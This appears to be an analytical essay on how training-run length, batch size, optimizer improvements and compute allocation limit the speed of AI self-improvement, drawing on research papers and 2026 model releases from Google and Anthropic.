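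Sevilla and colleagues reply that labs don't have to plan this way for the limit to hold. Many labs start runs at different times, and the lab that releases the most compute-intensive model in any quarter will be the one whose run was closest to the best length. This reply works if the labs have similar budgets. A lab with ten times its rivals' budget could choose a bad run length and still release the most compute-intensive model.

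### Faster progress makes shorter runs worthwhile

The formula weakens the premise that training takes months, because the best run length shrinks as algorithms improve faster, and a software intelligence explosion would make them improve much faster. With a fixed stock of chips, the best length is about 1.44 times the period in which algorithms double in efficiency. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as Epoch estimates, they would double in efficiency every 23 days and the best run would last 33 days.

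In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software doubles every 11 days, so the best training run would last 16 days. A 100-day run would end with about 3% of the effective compute of a 16-day run that used the same chips and finished on the same day, because its recipe would be almost three months older. This comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of the longer run, since not all of those doublings would make training more efficient. Even so, it suggests that a lab wouldn't keep doing 100-day runs for long if software were doubling every 11 days.

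Long training runs make sense partly because algorithms currently improve slowly. If algorithms improved faster, run length is one of the first things a lab would change, so it is a mistake to treat today's run length as fixed when estimating how fast AI could improve.

However, the formula treats the rate of progress as given. If algorithms improve quickly only because successor models do the research, the rate depends on how soon those models finish training. A lab would then have to shorten its runs step by step as progress sped up, much as in Davidson's calculation, rather than cut them to 16 days in advance and count on the 11-day doublings to follow.

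Shorter runs also do less computation on the same chips, so a 16-day run performs about a sixteenth as many operations as an 8.6-month run. Algorithms that double in efficiency every 11 days would make up the difference in 44 days, provided that efficiency gains fully substitute for computation. If a much better model needs some minimum amount of computation however efficient its algorithms are, the lab would have to use more chips or wait longer. How much adding chips can shorten a run depends partly on physical limits, which this formula ignores.

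### Why frequent releases don't imply short generations

Even a precise figure for run length would not give the generation time. For successor training without overlap, the generation time is roughly

research with the current model + training run + delay before the successor does research.

This sum does not include the release interval. The final delay is the time between the end of training and internal use, which the public can't observe directly. Epoch notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. A lab can use a model for its own research before announcing it, so the public gap is best treated as an upper limit on the internal delay.

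A higher version number doesn't always mean more pretraining compute. Transformer reports, citing Epoch, that OpenAI's GPT-5, launched in summer 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, launched that February. OpenAI could have waited for enough chips to do a much larger pretraining run, but it was under pressure from competitors to release something better, so it improved the model through reasoning training, which takes place after pretraining.

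A lab can also release models more often by overlapping its training runs. Suppose each run takes six months and the lab starts a new one every two months, on a third of its chips. Once the first run is finished, a new model arrives every two months:

| Model | Run starts | Run ends | Newest finished model when the run starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | month 6 | an older model |
| B | month 2 | month 8 | an older model |
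| C | month 4 | month 10 | an older model |
| D | month 6 | month 12 | A |
| E | month 8 | month 14 | B |

Model B comes out two months after model A, but A could not have helped design it, because the lab settled B's recipe four months before A existed. The first model that A can help design is D, which comes out six months after A. The release interval is therefore two months, but the generation time is at least six months, even if the research takes no time.

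Overlapping training runs saves some waiting. If each run takes six months to produce a finished model, starting one every two months instead of every six cuts the average time a new idea waits for the next run from three months to one. The idea then reaches a finished model after seven months on average instead of nine. But on a fixed stock of chips, more frequent starts leave each model a smaller share of the compute.

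Google's models overlapped like this in 2026. *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (9to5Google, 2026) reports that in July, Google was still testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners when it said that its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" was under way for the next generation. The finished version of Gemini 3.5 Pro therefore came too late to help choose the recipe for that run, though it could still have helped with post-training.

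### Four Gemini models in seven weeks

Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. The launches came 16 days apart on average. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, has credited recursive self-improvement with part of the faster schedule, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The launches would amount to a very fast self-improvement loop, with a new generation about every two weeks, only if each model had helped to build the next from scratch.

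That would require Google to pretrain, post-train and test each new model in about 16 days, far less time than any known frontier run has taken. More likely, Google did most of the work on the four models in parallel, or several of them share one pretrained base, the network as it is after pretraining. A developer can post-train the same base again and release it as a new model.

Google did this with the previous family. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification of any earlier model, and that each later model in the Gemini 3 Pro family is based on it. Google DeepMind's technical description of Gemini 3 Pro, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), dates from November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers back to Gemini 3 Pro for architecture and training data. Google was still extending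 the wider Gemini 3 family in August 2026, with a model that, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), was based on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Whether all four Gemini 4 models share a base is less certain. Google's announcement in July described a single pretraining run, which suggests they do, but differences in the models' speed and price suggest otherwise. Neon scores 61 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, one point above the earlier Gemini 4 Carbon, but it writes about 110 tokens a second to Carbon's 57, and its tokens cost 25% less. Neon may therefore be a smaller network, in which case it can't be Carbon's weights with more post-training. Google could have pretrained a smaller model alongside a larger one, or trained it on the larger one's outputs. Alternatively, Neon could be the same size as Carbon, and Google could have found a faster way to run it.

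None of these possibilities implies four full generations in seven weeks, but the launches could include one or two rounds of a shorter improvement loop. If the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, helped improve the post-training of a later one, and the later one is better at AI research, that was a generation without a new pretraining run. The gains from such loops depend on how much new post-training can improve an old base model. Neon's one-point gain over Carbon is small, though the index wasn't designed to measure research ability.

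The time between new base models is a better rough guide to the long loop. Gemini 3 Pro's model card appeared in November 2025, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Argon on September 30, 2026. If Argon was the next new base model, the two came ten to eleven months apart. The interval would be shorter if Gemini 3.5 also had a new base model. The launch date is debatable too, because Google gave developers, businesses and consumers access to Argon only on October 13, according to a second post by Kavukcuoglu.

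Google had commercial reasons to release models in between. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, a July analyst note, describes Google moving to new models and updates almost every month to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Interim models also filled the gap left by the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro while Gemini 4 was still in pretraining. That leaves at most about ten weeks for post-training and testing between the end of Gemini 4's pretraining and Argon's announcement. Calculating the length of the pretraining run would require its start date.

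AI could still have sped up the schedule, as Kavukcuoglu believes. A model that debugs code and sets up experiments can help a team finish several releases sooner. That makes the team more productive, but it speeds up the self-improvement loop only if models that are better at AI research also arrive sooner.

### Reporting generation times

Outsiders have to infer training times and the gaps between generations from launch dates and model cards, so Ord's proposal that labs report their generation times is useful. Labs would need to report pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, because the two loops can run at very different speeds and a single average would hide this. A lab might take ten months to produce a new base model while improving its automated researchers every month through reinforcement learning.

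A report would need dates that labs don't have to reveal when they launch a product: when a model started doing research, when the lab settled on the successor's recipe, when the training run began and ended, and when the successor started doing research. It would also need a measure of how much better the successor is at research. Without one, a lab that updates its internal model every week with trivial gains would appear to have a faster self-improvement loop than a lab that makes large gains every six months.

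Some loops will be hard to date because, as Ord acknowledges, not all of them will have clear, discrete generations of AI. If a lab updates a model's weights a little every day, or if five models at different stages all contribute to the same recipe, someone has to decide which improvement led to which. Regulators would need a common rule, such as counting from the first day a model does a substantial share of the research. Otherwise, labs' figures would not be comparable.

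The information would matter most if the loop sped up while the launch schedule stayed the same. If a lab launched one major model a year and its generation time fell from six months to one month, it would go through twelve generations between launches instead of two, but the public would still see one release a year. Ord worries that self-improvement could produce larger jumps in capability between releases, leaving society less chance to learn from the problems of intermediate models.

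## How far more chips can shorten a training run

A lab that wants a much shorter training run has to fit the same work into less time. The third premise of the argument from training cycles is that buying more chips won't achieve this, because of the order in which the work happens. In each update, the chips process a batch of training examples, work out how changing each weight would reduce the model's error on them, and average the results. The next update starts from the changed weights, so a lab can't simply do a million updates at once. The length of a run is therefore

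run length = number of updates × time per update.

More chips can shorten a training run in two ways. They can process a larger batch in the same time, so the model needs fewer updates, or they can divide the work of each update more finely, so each update finishes sooner.

### Larger batches and fewer updates

A small batch gives a noisy estimate of how the weights should change. Doubling it removes noise that would otherwise have taken another update to average out, so training needs about half as many updates. Once the estimate is accurate, extra examples add very little. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a trade-off between time and data, which can be written as two formulas:

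updates = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

data = E_min(1 + B/B_crit)

B is the batch size. S_min is the smallest number of updates needed to reach a given level of performance, however large the batch, and E_min is the smallest amount of data needed to reach it. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of data.

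Suppose a run at the critical batch size takes 100 days, and the lab adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so the time per update stays constant.

| Batch size and number of chips, relative to the 100-day run | Run length | Compute, relative to the 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 250 days | 0.63 |
| 1 | 100 days | 1 |
| 2 | 75 days | 1.5 |
| 4 | 62.5 days | 2.5 |
| 10 | 55 days | 5.5 |
| 100 | 50.5 days | 50.5 |

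With four times as many chips, the run takes 62.5 days and uses 2.5 times the compute. Adding more chips this way can never shorten it to less than 50 days.

The premise looks much weaker if the lab starts below the critical batch size. With four times the chips, a 100-day run at a quarter of that size falls to 40 days and uses 60% more compute. Adding still more chips can't shorten it below 20 days. Some labs probably do start below the critical size. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) compared its own estimates with a batch-size formula from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. For a range of modern model sizes, the formula generally gives batches larger than the most data-efficient size but smaller than the critical one.

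Bergsma and colleagues also found that the 2018 trade-off fits language models well, except at very small batch sizes. The formulas imply that the smallest batch always makes the best use of data, but in practice performance gets worse below a certain size. This matters little here, because a lab trying to shorten a training run uses large batches.

### Does the critical batch size keep growing?

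Bigger models train on more data, so the minimum length of future runs depends on how the critical batch size grows. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the effects of model size and data by training models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. The critical batch size hardly changed with model size when the data was fixed, but rose roughly with the square root of the number of tokens when the model was fixed. Encouragingly, Bergsma and colleagues found almost the same exponent despite using different data, a different architecture and training schedule, and a different definition of the threshold. Zhang and colleagues defined it as the batch size at which training needs 20% more data than the minimum, which is only a fifth of B_crit in the 2018 formulas.

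If critical batch size grows with the square root of the data, a run with 100 times the data has a critical batch size 10 times as large, so it needs at least 10 times as many updates. Labs usually increase model size and data together. When they do, 100 times the compute means about 10 times the data and 3.2 times the minimum number of updates. Larger runs are therefore harder to shorten with more chips, but the minimum number of updates grows much more slowly than compute.

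In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved versions of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, from different points in training. They continued training each version for 2 billion tokens with several batch sizes, to find the critical batch size, the largest that did about as well as smaller ones. It started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. If it stays there however long training continues, the minimum number of updates grows in direct proportion to the data. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether this pattern is compatible with the square-root law.

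Their results also suggest that a lab can shorten a run by starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size rises. When Merrill and colleagues did this with the 1-billion-weight model, they used 43% fewer updates than the original run and reached a slightly lower error. They found that the usual shortcut for estimating the critical batch size, measuring the noise in the updates, gave figures several orders of magnitude too low. A lab that relied on the shortcut may have been training far more slowly than it needed to.

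Work from 2026 supports the importance of data but leaves uncertain how fast the number of updates grows with it. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a formula with separate terms for model size, batch size and number of updates to a large set of existing runs. The number of updates needed to reach a target error again depended on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size. Schaipp also lists published rules for the batch size that gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of data. In these rules, the best batch size grows with data raised to a power between 0.38 and 0.69, so 100 times the data means 4 to 17 times as many updates. Small experiments can't settle this, partly because their batches may not be large enough to reach the threshold. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model trained on 10.4 billion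 tokens did almost equally well with every batch size up to 2 million tokens, the largest tested.

### Better updates

The minimum number of updates also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns the averaged results into changes to the weights. Most labs use optimizers that take little account of the curvature of the error, meaning how the best direction changes as the weights move. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested Gauss-Newton, an optimizer that uses much more of this information. With batches so large that larger ones would not help, Gauss-Newton reached the target error in 54 updates, compared with 292 for SOAP, a strong existing optimizer.

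That would cut a 50-day minimum to about nine days if each update took the same time, but a Gauss-Newton update takes longer because Abreu and colleagues compute it by running another optimizer for many steps, one after another. Their models had at most 150 million weights, and they present the method as a way to find out how much optimizers could improve, rather than as a practical optimizer. They also found that a simpler version, which treats each layer of the network separately, needed only 78 updates. If someone finds a fast approximation to it, the minimum length of a run could fall several-fold on the same hardware.

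### Training repeatedly on the same data

A shortage of good data would instead favour smaller batches. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) studied training on the same data many times, which labs may have to do if their computing power grows faster than the supply of text. A model trained this way can start to memorise the data. Noise from small batches seems to protect against this, so the best batch size is smaller than in ordinary pretraining. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and a billion tokens of data, the best size was 64 sequences, compared with 512 or more in typical recipes for models of that size.

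Training with small batches takes many more updates. Min extrapolated the results to a 70-billion-weight model with 10 trillion tokens of unique data. To get nearly everything it could from the data, the model would have to go through it about 214 times, in 340 million updates. At 2.1 seconds each, that would take 22.6 years. The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, and Min offers it only as an illustration. In practice, a lab would stop early or use larger batches and accept a worse model, because runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

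More chips can even produce a worse model in this setting if the lab uses them to enlarge the batch. Min's 1.5-billion-weight model did best with a large batch on 64 chips when there was time for about 8,000 updates. With time for 32,000, a small batch on 16 chips gave a better model than a large batch on more chips. The third premise is therefore strongest for labs that are short of data.

### How fast can one update be?

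The 50-day minimum in the earlier example assumes that the time per update is constant. A lab can shorten each update by dividing it among more chips, giving each chip different examples, different layers of the network, or a slice of the calculation within a layer. All three methods require the chips to exchange results. Bandwidth (the amount of data that can move each second) and latency (the delay before even a tiny message arrives or a tiny calculation finishes) then limit the speed.

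Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled both in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. For three-month runs on Nvidia's H100 chips, they found that chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data once a run exceeds about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. They expected the largest runs to reach that size in about three years if growth continued at the same rate. Past this point, extra chips still shorten a run, but by less. If the share of time that chips spend working falls with the cube root of their number, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest it might, eight times as many chips do the work four times as fast.

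Latency sets a minimum training time that more chips cannot reduce. "Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training" uses a simplified network of 100 blocks, each with two large matrix multiplications. Every update passes through the blocks forwards and then backwards, which takes 400 multiplications in sequence. At the paper's estimate of 9 microseconds of delay for each, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. With batches of 4 million tokens, a run of more than about 2 × 10^31 FLOP therefore cannot finish in three months.

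Both thresholds are proportional to the square of the time available, so a lab that wants to finish in nine days instead of 90 can do only a hundredth as much training before reaching each one. A run of 10^27 FLOP, about ten times the largest in 2024, could shrink to around 20 days before its chips became inefficient, and latency would prevent it from finishing in less than about 15 hours. For the 10^29 FLOP run in Davidson's spreadsheet, the minimum is about 200 days if the chips are to stay efficient and about six days if they are not. His 100-day starting point would therefore already use H100s somewhat inefficiently.

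Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge that these thresholds could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Tenfold lower latency and a much faster network throughout the cluster would raise the efficient threshold to about 5 × 10^31 FLOP. The batch size matters even more. They assumed that it grows with compute to the power of one sixth, but if the power is about one third, as in DeepSeek's formula, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The square-root law for data corresponds to a power of one quarter when model and data grow together, which is halfway between their cautious and optimistic cases.

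A lab can also choose a model that trains faster. Wide networks with few layers have fewer calculations that must run in sequence. Small models trained on unusually large amounts of data can also be faster, because each update involves less work and the extra data raises the critical batch size. Bergsma and colleagues found that with large batches, a 266-million-weight model trained on 80 tokens per weight beat a 610-million-weight model trained on 20 tokens per weight, on both training time and compute. The small model's advantage shrinks if the lab can efficiently split the work within a large model across chips.

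### Practice tasks that take hours

In reinforcement learning, a further limit is that the model has to attempt a task before it can learn from the result, though more chips allow more attempts at once. McCandlish and colleagues describe a system for the video game Dota 2 that trained on batches of more than a million moments of play, from tens of thousands of games running in parallel. Simple Atari games needed batches of only several thousand moments. The researchers expected complex tasks to benefit from larger batches because chance affects the outcome more and it is harder to tell which action led to success.

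But running a thousand attempts in parallel doesn't make any of them finish sooner. If each attempt takes 12 hours and every update needs completed attempts by the current model, 1,000 updates take at least 500 days.

Asynchronous training relieves this by updating the model while attempts by older versions are still running. Suppose the lab accepts attempts that began up to k updates ago. Each version of the model must then come at least one attempt's length after the version k updates earlier, so

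minimum run length = number of updates × length of an attempt / k.

With k at 10, the run takes 50 days instead of 500. A larger k would shorten it further, but the model would increasingly be learning from mistakes it no longer makes. At some point it would need more updates to make up for the stale experience.

Faster chips shorten only the part of an attempt that the model spends writing, not the hours it spends waiting for a laboratory instrument or a person's reply. Practising AI research complicates this because an attempt may include training a small model, which requires its own sequence of updates. A lab could use shorter tasks or reward partial progress, which would help if the skills carried over to long projects. If they didn't, reinforcement learning could take longer than pretraining, and the limit on pretraining would no longer determine how soon a successor is ready.

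### Using efficiency gains to save time

A lab that can't get more chips can still use its efficiency gains to shorten a run, as Forethought's note on retraining assumes.

How easily an efficiency gain shortens a training run depends on the kind of gain. Suppose a new method halves the data that a model needs, and the square-root law still applies. The critical batch size and the minimum number of updates then both fall by about 29%. To finish in half the time at the critical batch size, the lab must also complete each update in about 29% less time, by spreading the smaller batch over the same chips. After a 32-fold gain, the run would need 5.7 times fewer updates, and each would have to be 5.7 times as fast for the run to be 32 times shorter. Repeated gains therefore bring a lab closer to the limits of bandwidth and latency even if it adds no chips. A method that instead reduces the compute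 needed to process the same data reaches those limits sooner, because the number of updates stays the same and all the time saved must come from faster updates.

AI systems have started to find such gains. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that found algorithmic improvements that cut the training time of large language models by 1%. That would save one day in a 100-day run, and halving the run would take 69 such improvements in a row. Epoch estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year, which means the field as a whole gains 1% about every three days. AlphaEvolve's contribution was far too small to noticeably change the length of a generation.

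### Estimating the floor

The minimum length of a pretraining run is the smallest workable number of updates multiplied by the shortest workable time per update, and both are very uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure of 3.6 milliseconds per update assumes that a lab can keep dividing the work until only the fixed delays remain. Min's simulation of H100 clusters is more conservative because it never divides the batch more finely than one sequence per copy of the model. Dividing each copy of the 70-billion-weight model among eight times as many chips makes training 3.75 times as fast, which would reduce an update from 2.1 seconds to about 0.56, and further division doesn't help.

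The table applies both figures to a run of 10^27 FLOP in which the model uses every weight to process every token. With the usual 20 tokens per weight, the model has about 2.9 trillion weights and trains on 58 trillion tokens.

| Batch size | Updates | Run length at 3.6 milliseconds each | Run length at 0.56 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption) | 14 million | 14 hours | 94 days |
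| 17 million tokens (Merrill and colleagues' plateau) | 3.4 million | 3.4 hours | 22 days |
| 67 million tokens (Zhang and colleagues' law, extrapolated) | 0.86 million | 51 minutes | 6 days |

The shorter times are lower bounds that no real cluster would come close to. The longer ones are more realistic but probably still too short, since a model this big would have more layers than the 70-billion-weight model they are based on. The batch size is also extrapolated thousands of times beyond Zhang and colleagues' data.

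For pretraining on current hardware, a physical minimum of one to several weeks seems more plausible than three months, provided that batches of tens of millions of tokens work at this scale. That is close to the 20-day loop in the earlier example, although a real loop would also include research, post-training and testing. If batches can't grow much beyond 4 million tokens, the minimum is roughly three months, and today's runs are already near it.

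In Min's setup, reaching the floor would take more than 500,000 chips even for the 70-billion-weight model, with a batch of 67 million tokens processed at full speed. The lab couldn't use any of those chips for research until the run ended.

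## The compute each generation uses and what is left for experiments

A lab that gave every chip to one training run would have to stop its experiments until the run ended. The fourth premise of the argument from training cycles is the weaker claim that the run uses compute that research also needs. How much this slows progress depends on the run's share of the lab's compute and on how much losing that compute hurts research.

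Each generation has used far more compute than the last. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year. This implies that training compute has grown roughly 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same growth rate for the total stock of AI chips, which doubles about every seven months. On these figures, the largest runs have used a roughly constant share of the chip supply.

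The final run also uses only a small part of a lab's research and development (R&D) compute. Epoch analyst Josh You estimated that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments, meaning all training that didn't directly affect the weights of a public product. Cunningham and colleagues report similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the Olmo 3 family. These shares leave out the chips that serve customers, and no public data show how much compute labs use to run AI models as researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things that labs should report, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation.

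Whitfill and Wu rely on a report in The Information that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024, whereas You's estimate for the same year has it spending nine times as much on research as on training. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. You would count a large model that OpenAI trained but never released as an experiment, but an accountant could easily record it as training.

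### What a larger final run costs

Suppose a lab makes one final training run a year, using 10% of the year's R&D compute. A six-month run would occupy 20% of the R&D chips, and a 100-day run would occupy 37%. Even with every chip, the run would take 36.5 days, so the lab can't shorten it very far with the chips it already has. If the 100-day run already uses the critical batch size, larger batches waste computation. Using every R&D chip would then shorten the run only to about 68 days. The run would use 19% of the year's compute instead of 10%, and all experiments would stop for more than two months.

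If the lab keeps the training run at its normal length, research loses little compute. At the 2024 split, it would lose a tenth of the lab's chips, whereas Davidson's spreadsheet model of retraining allocates half of them to training. The spreadsheet therefore probably overstates this part of the slowdown, unless labs shift much more compute to training once AI does the research.

A larger run leaves room for even fewer experiments if the experiments have to grow along with the model. The table shows how many tests as large as the final run a lab could do with its remaining R&D compute.

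| Final run's share of R&D compute | Left for experiments | Full-size tests this would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9 |
| 20% | 80% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |

If a lab doubles its final training run from 10% to 20% of its compute, the share left for experiments falls by only a ninth, from 90% to 80%. But a full-size test also takes twice as much compute, so the lab can run four instead of nine. Labs do most of their testing on much smaller models, and the number of those tests falls by the same proportion if each uses a fixed fraction of the final run's compute. If that fraction is a hundredth, the lab goes from 900 tests to 400.

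### Can better researchers make up for fewer experiments?

A lab that is short of experiment compute might compensate with more or better research labour. Whitfill and Wu describe the hopeful case, in which researchers design experiments more carefully, choose the most promising ones and test ideas at small scale. Sceptics reply that even a carefully considered idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of compute. Whether labour can replace compute matters for a software intelligence explosion, because AI could greatly multiply research labour while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

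The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a lab responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are called substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are called complements, and the scarce input eventually limits output. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

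Whitfill and Wu write research effort as

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is research compute, L is research labour and γ sets the weight on compute. The next table uses this formula with equal weights. It shows how much research effort rises if labour grows and compute doesn't.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 times |
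| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double the effort. The rows differ fairly little at ten times the labour but enormously at a thousand times. A lab whose researchers have become ten times as productive might therefore see healthy gains while close to a limit, and it could not easily tell from its recent progress which row described it.

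The conditions for an explosion differ just as sharply. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the efficiency of algorithms A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ.

The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as algorithms improve, and λ has the same role as in Ord's model, where better algorithms also mean more AI labour. If σ is above 1, this feedback produces an explosion whenever φ + λ exceeds 1, which is Ord's condition in different symbols. Whitfill and Wu regard that as possible. If σ is below 1, F stops growing because there isn't enough compute, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. They consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

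### Opposite results from the same labs

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and the labs used more of it per employee. From the size of this response, Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

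They then tried a second version in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the frontier model, rather than the amount of compute. It gave a σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

The result reverses because the two versions price compute differently. In both, the labs shifted their spending from wages to compute. The price of a single operation fell, and when a firm spends a larger share of its budget on something that is getting cheaper, it can easily substitute that thing for other inputs. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because the frontier models grew so quickly. Spending a larger share on something that is getting more expensive suggests that the labs couldn't do without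 it.

The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every lab. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second regression can estimate substitution only from changes in the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. If the true ratio was constant, even at nine to one, the error wouldn't affect σ, but it would if the ratio changed over the decade.

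The first result is also less reliable than it looks. Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks leave it qualitatively unchanged, and most do, with estimates of σ between about 1.5 and 2.8. But when they calculate the price of compute differently, σ falls to 0.89, which is just low enough to imply complements. They also point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The second version describes research more realistically, since a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, but the first rests on better data.

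### A middle estimate

A σ of exactly 1 gives a simpler formula, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, and several people now use it to reason about AI research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, suggests that

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

Here labour means the speed at which everyone at the lab works. If staff did everything four times as fast with the same chips, software would improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes roughly a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. The exponents are his guesses, and he finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order. He trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

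The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a larger final run slows software progress. Doubling the run's compute provides the same gain as about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress at the current rate of threefold a year. If the run grows from 10% to 20% of R&D compute and research depends on raw compute, software progress slows by about 5%, and the lab stays ahead of where the smaller run would have left it for 12 years. If research instead depends on the number of tests at a fixed fraction of the final run's size, progress slows by about 31%, and the advantage lasts two years.

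At ten times today's pace of software progress, the same doubling would be worth only about three weeks of research. The lab would be behind again after 15 months in the first case and two and a half months in the second. Large runs are therefore more worthwhile when research is slow. A lab in a software explosion would have good reason to keep its training runs small and do many experiments, provided that small runs could still produce better models.

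It would also have to divide its research chips between experiments and the AI researchers that design them. If AI did all the research and Greenblatt's exponents applied to the number of AI researchers, the best division would give 55% of the chips to the AI researchers and 45% to experiments. A lab that had previously used nearly all its research chips for experiments would have to cut its experiment compute by more than half. The best share for the AI researchers is probably lower, because Greenblatt thinks having several times as many workers is much less useful than making the same workers several times as fast.

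### How much past progress depended on more compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, avoids choosing a value for σ. Cunningham and colleagues argue that nobody yet understands how human researchers, AI and experiments combine, and that a narrower question may be easier to answer: when models get a little better, how much more research gets done? Their condition for progress that keeps accelerating, with no growth in staff or compute, is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

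- the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

A shortage of experiment compute would show up in the second number, which would shrink as models improved but had to wait for chips.

Cunningham and colleagues quantify this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this calculation rough and say that the figure has been rising lately, so it could cross the threshold soon. The estimate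 also reflects conditions in which labs keep adding chips, so it can't show how much AI would help if experiment compute stopped growing.

Most of the growth in research effort seems to have come from compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff numbers at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year, chips grew 3.3-fold, and salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing models. If each input is weighted by its share of spending, as they recommend, research effort grew about threefold a year, and compute supplied over 70% of that growth. With a fixed stock of chips, AI labour would have to replace compute's contribution before it could speed up progress.

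One cited estimate is that pretraining algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. Some apparent software progress may therefore be available only to a lab whose training runs keep growing.

Labs can buy more chips, and better AI helps pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger model, in which more capable AI raises revenue and revenue buys compute for training, experiments and AI researchers. They expect this loop to be slower than the software loop, though it is already under way for a single company.

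### Faster progress at Anthropic

The evaluation group METR placed staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026, where they examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

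On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

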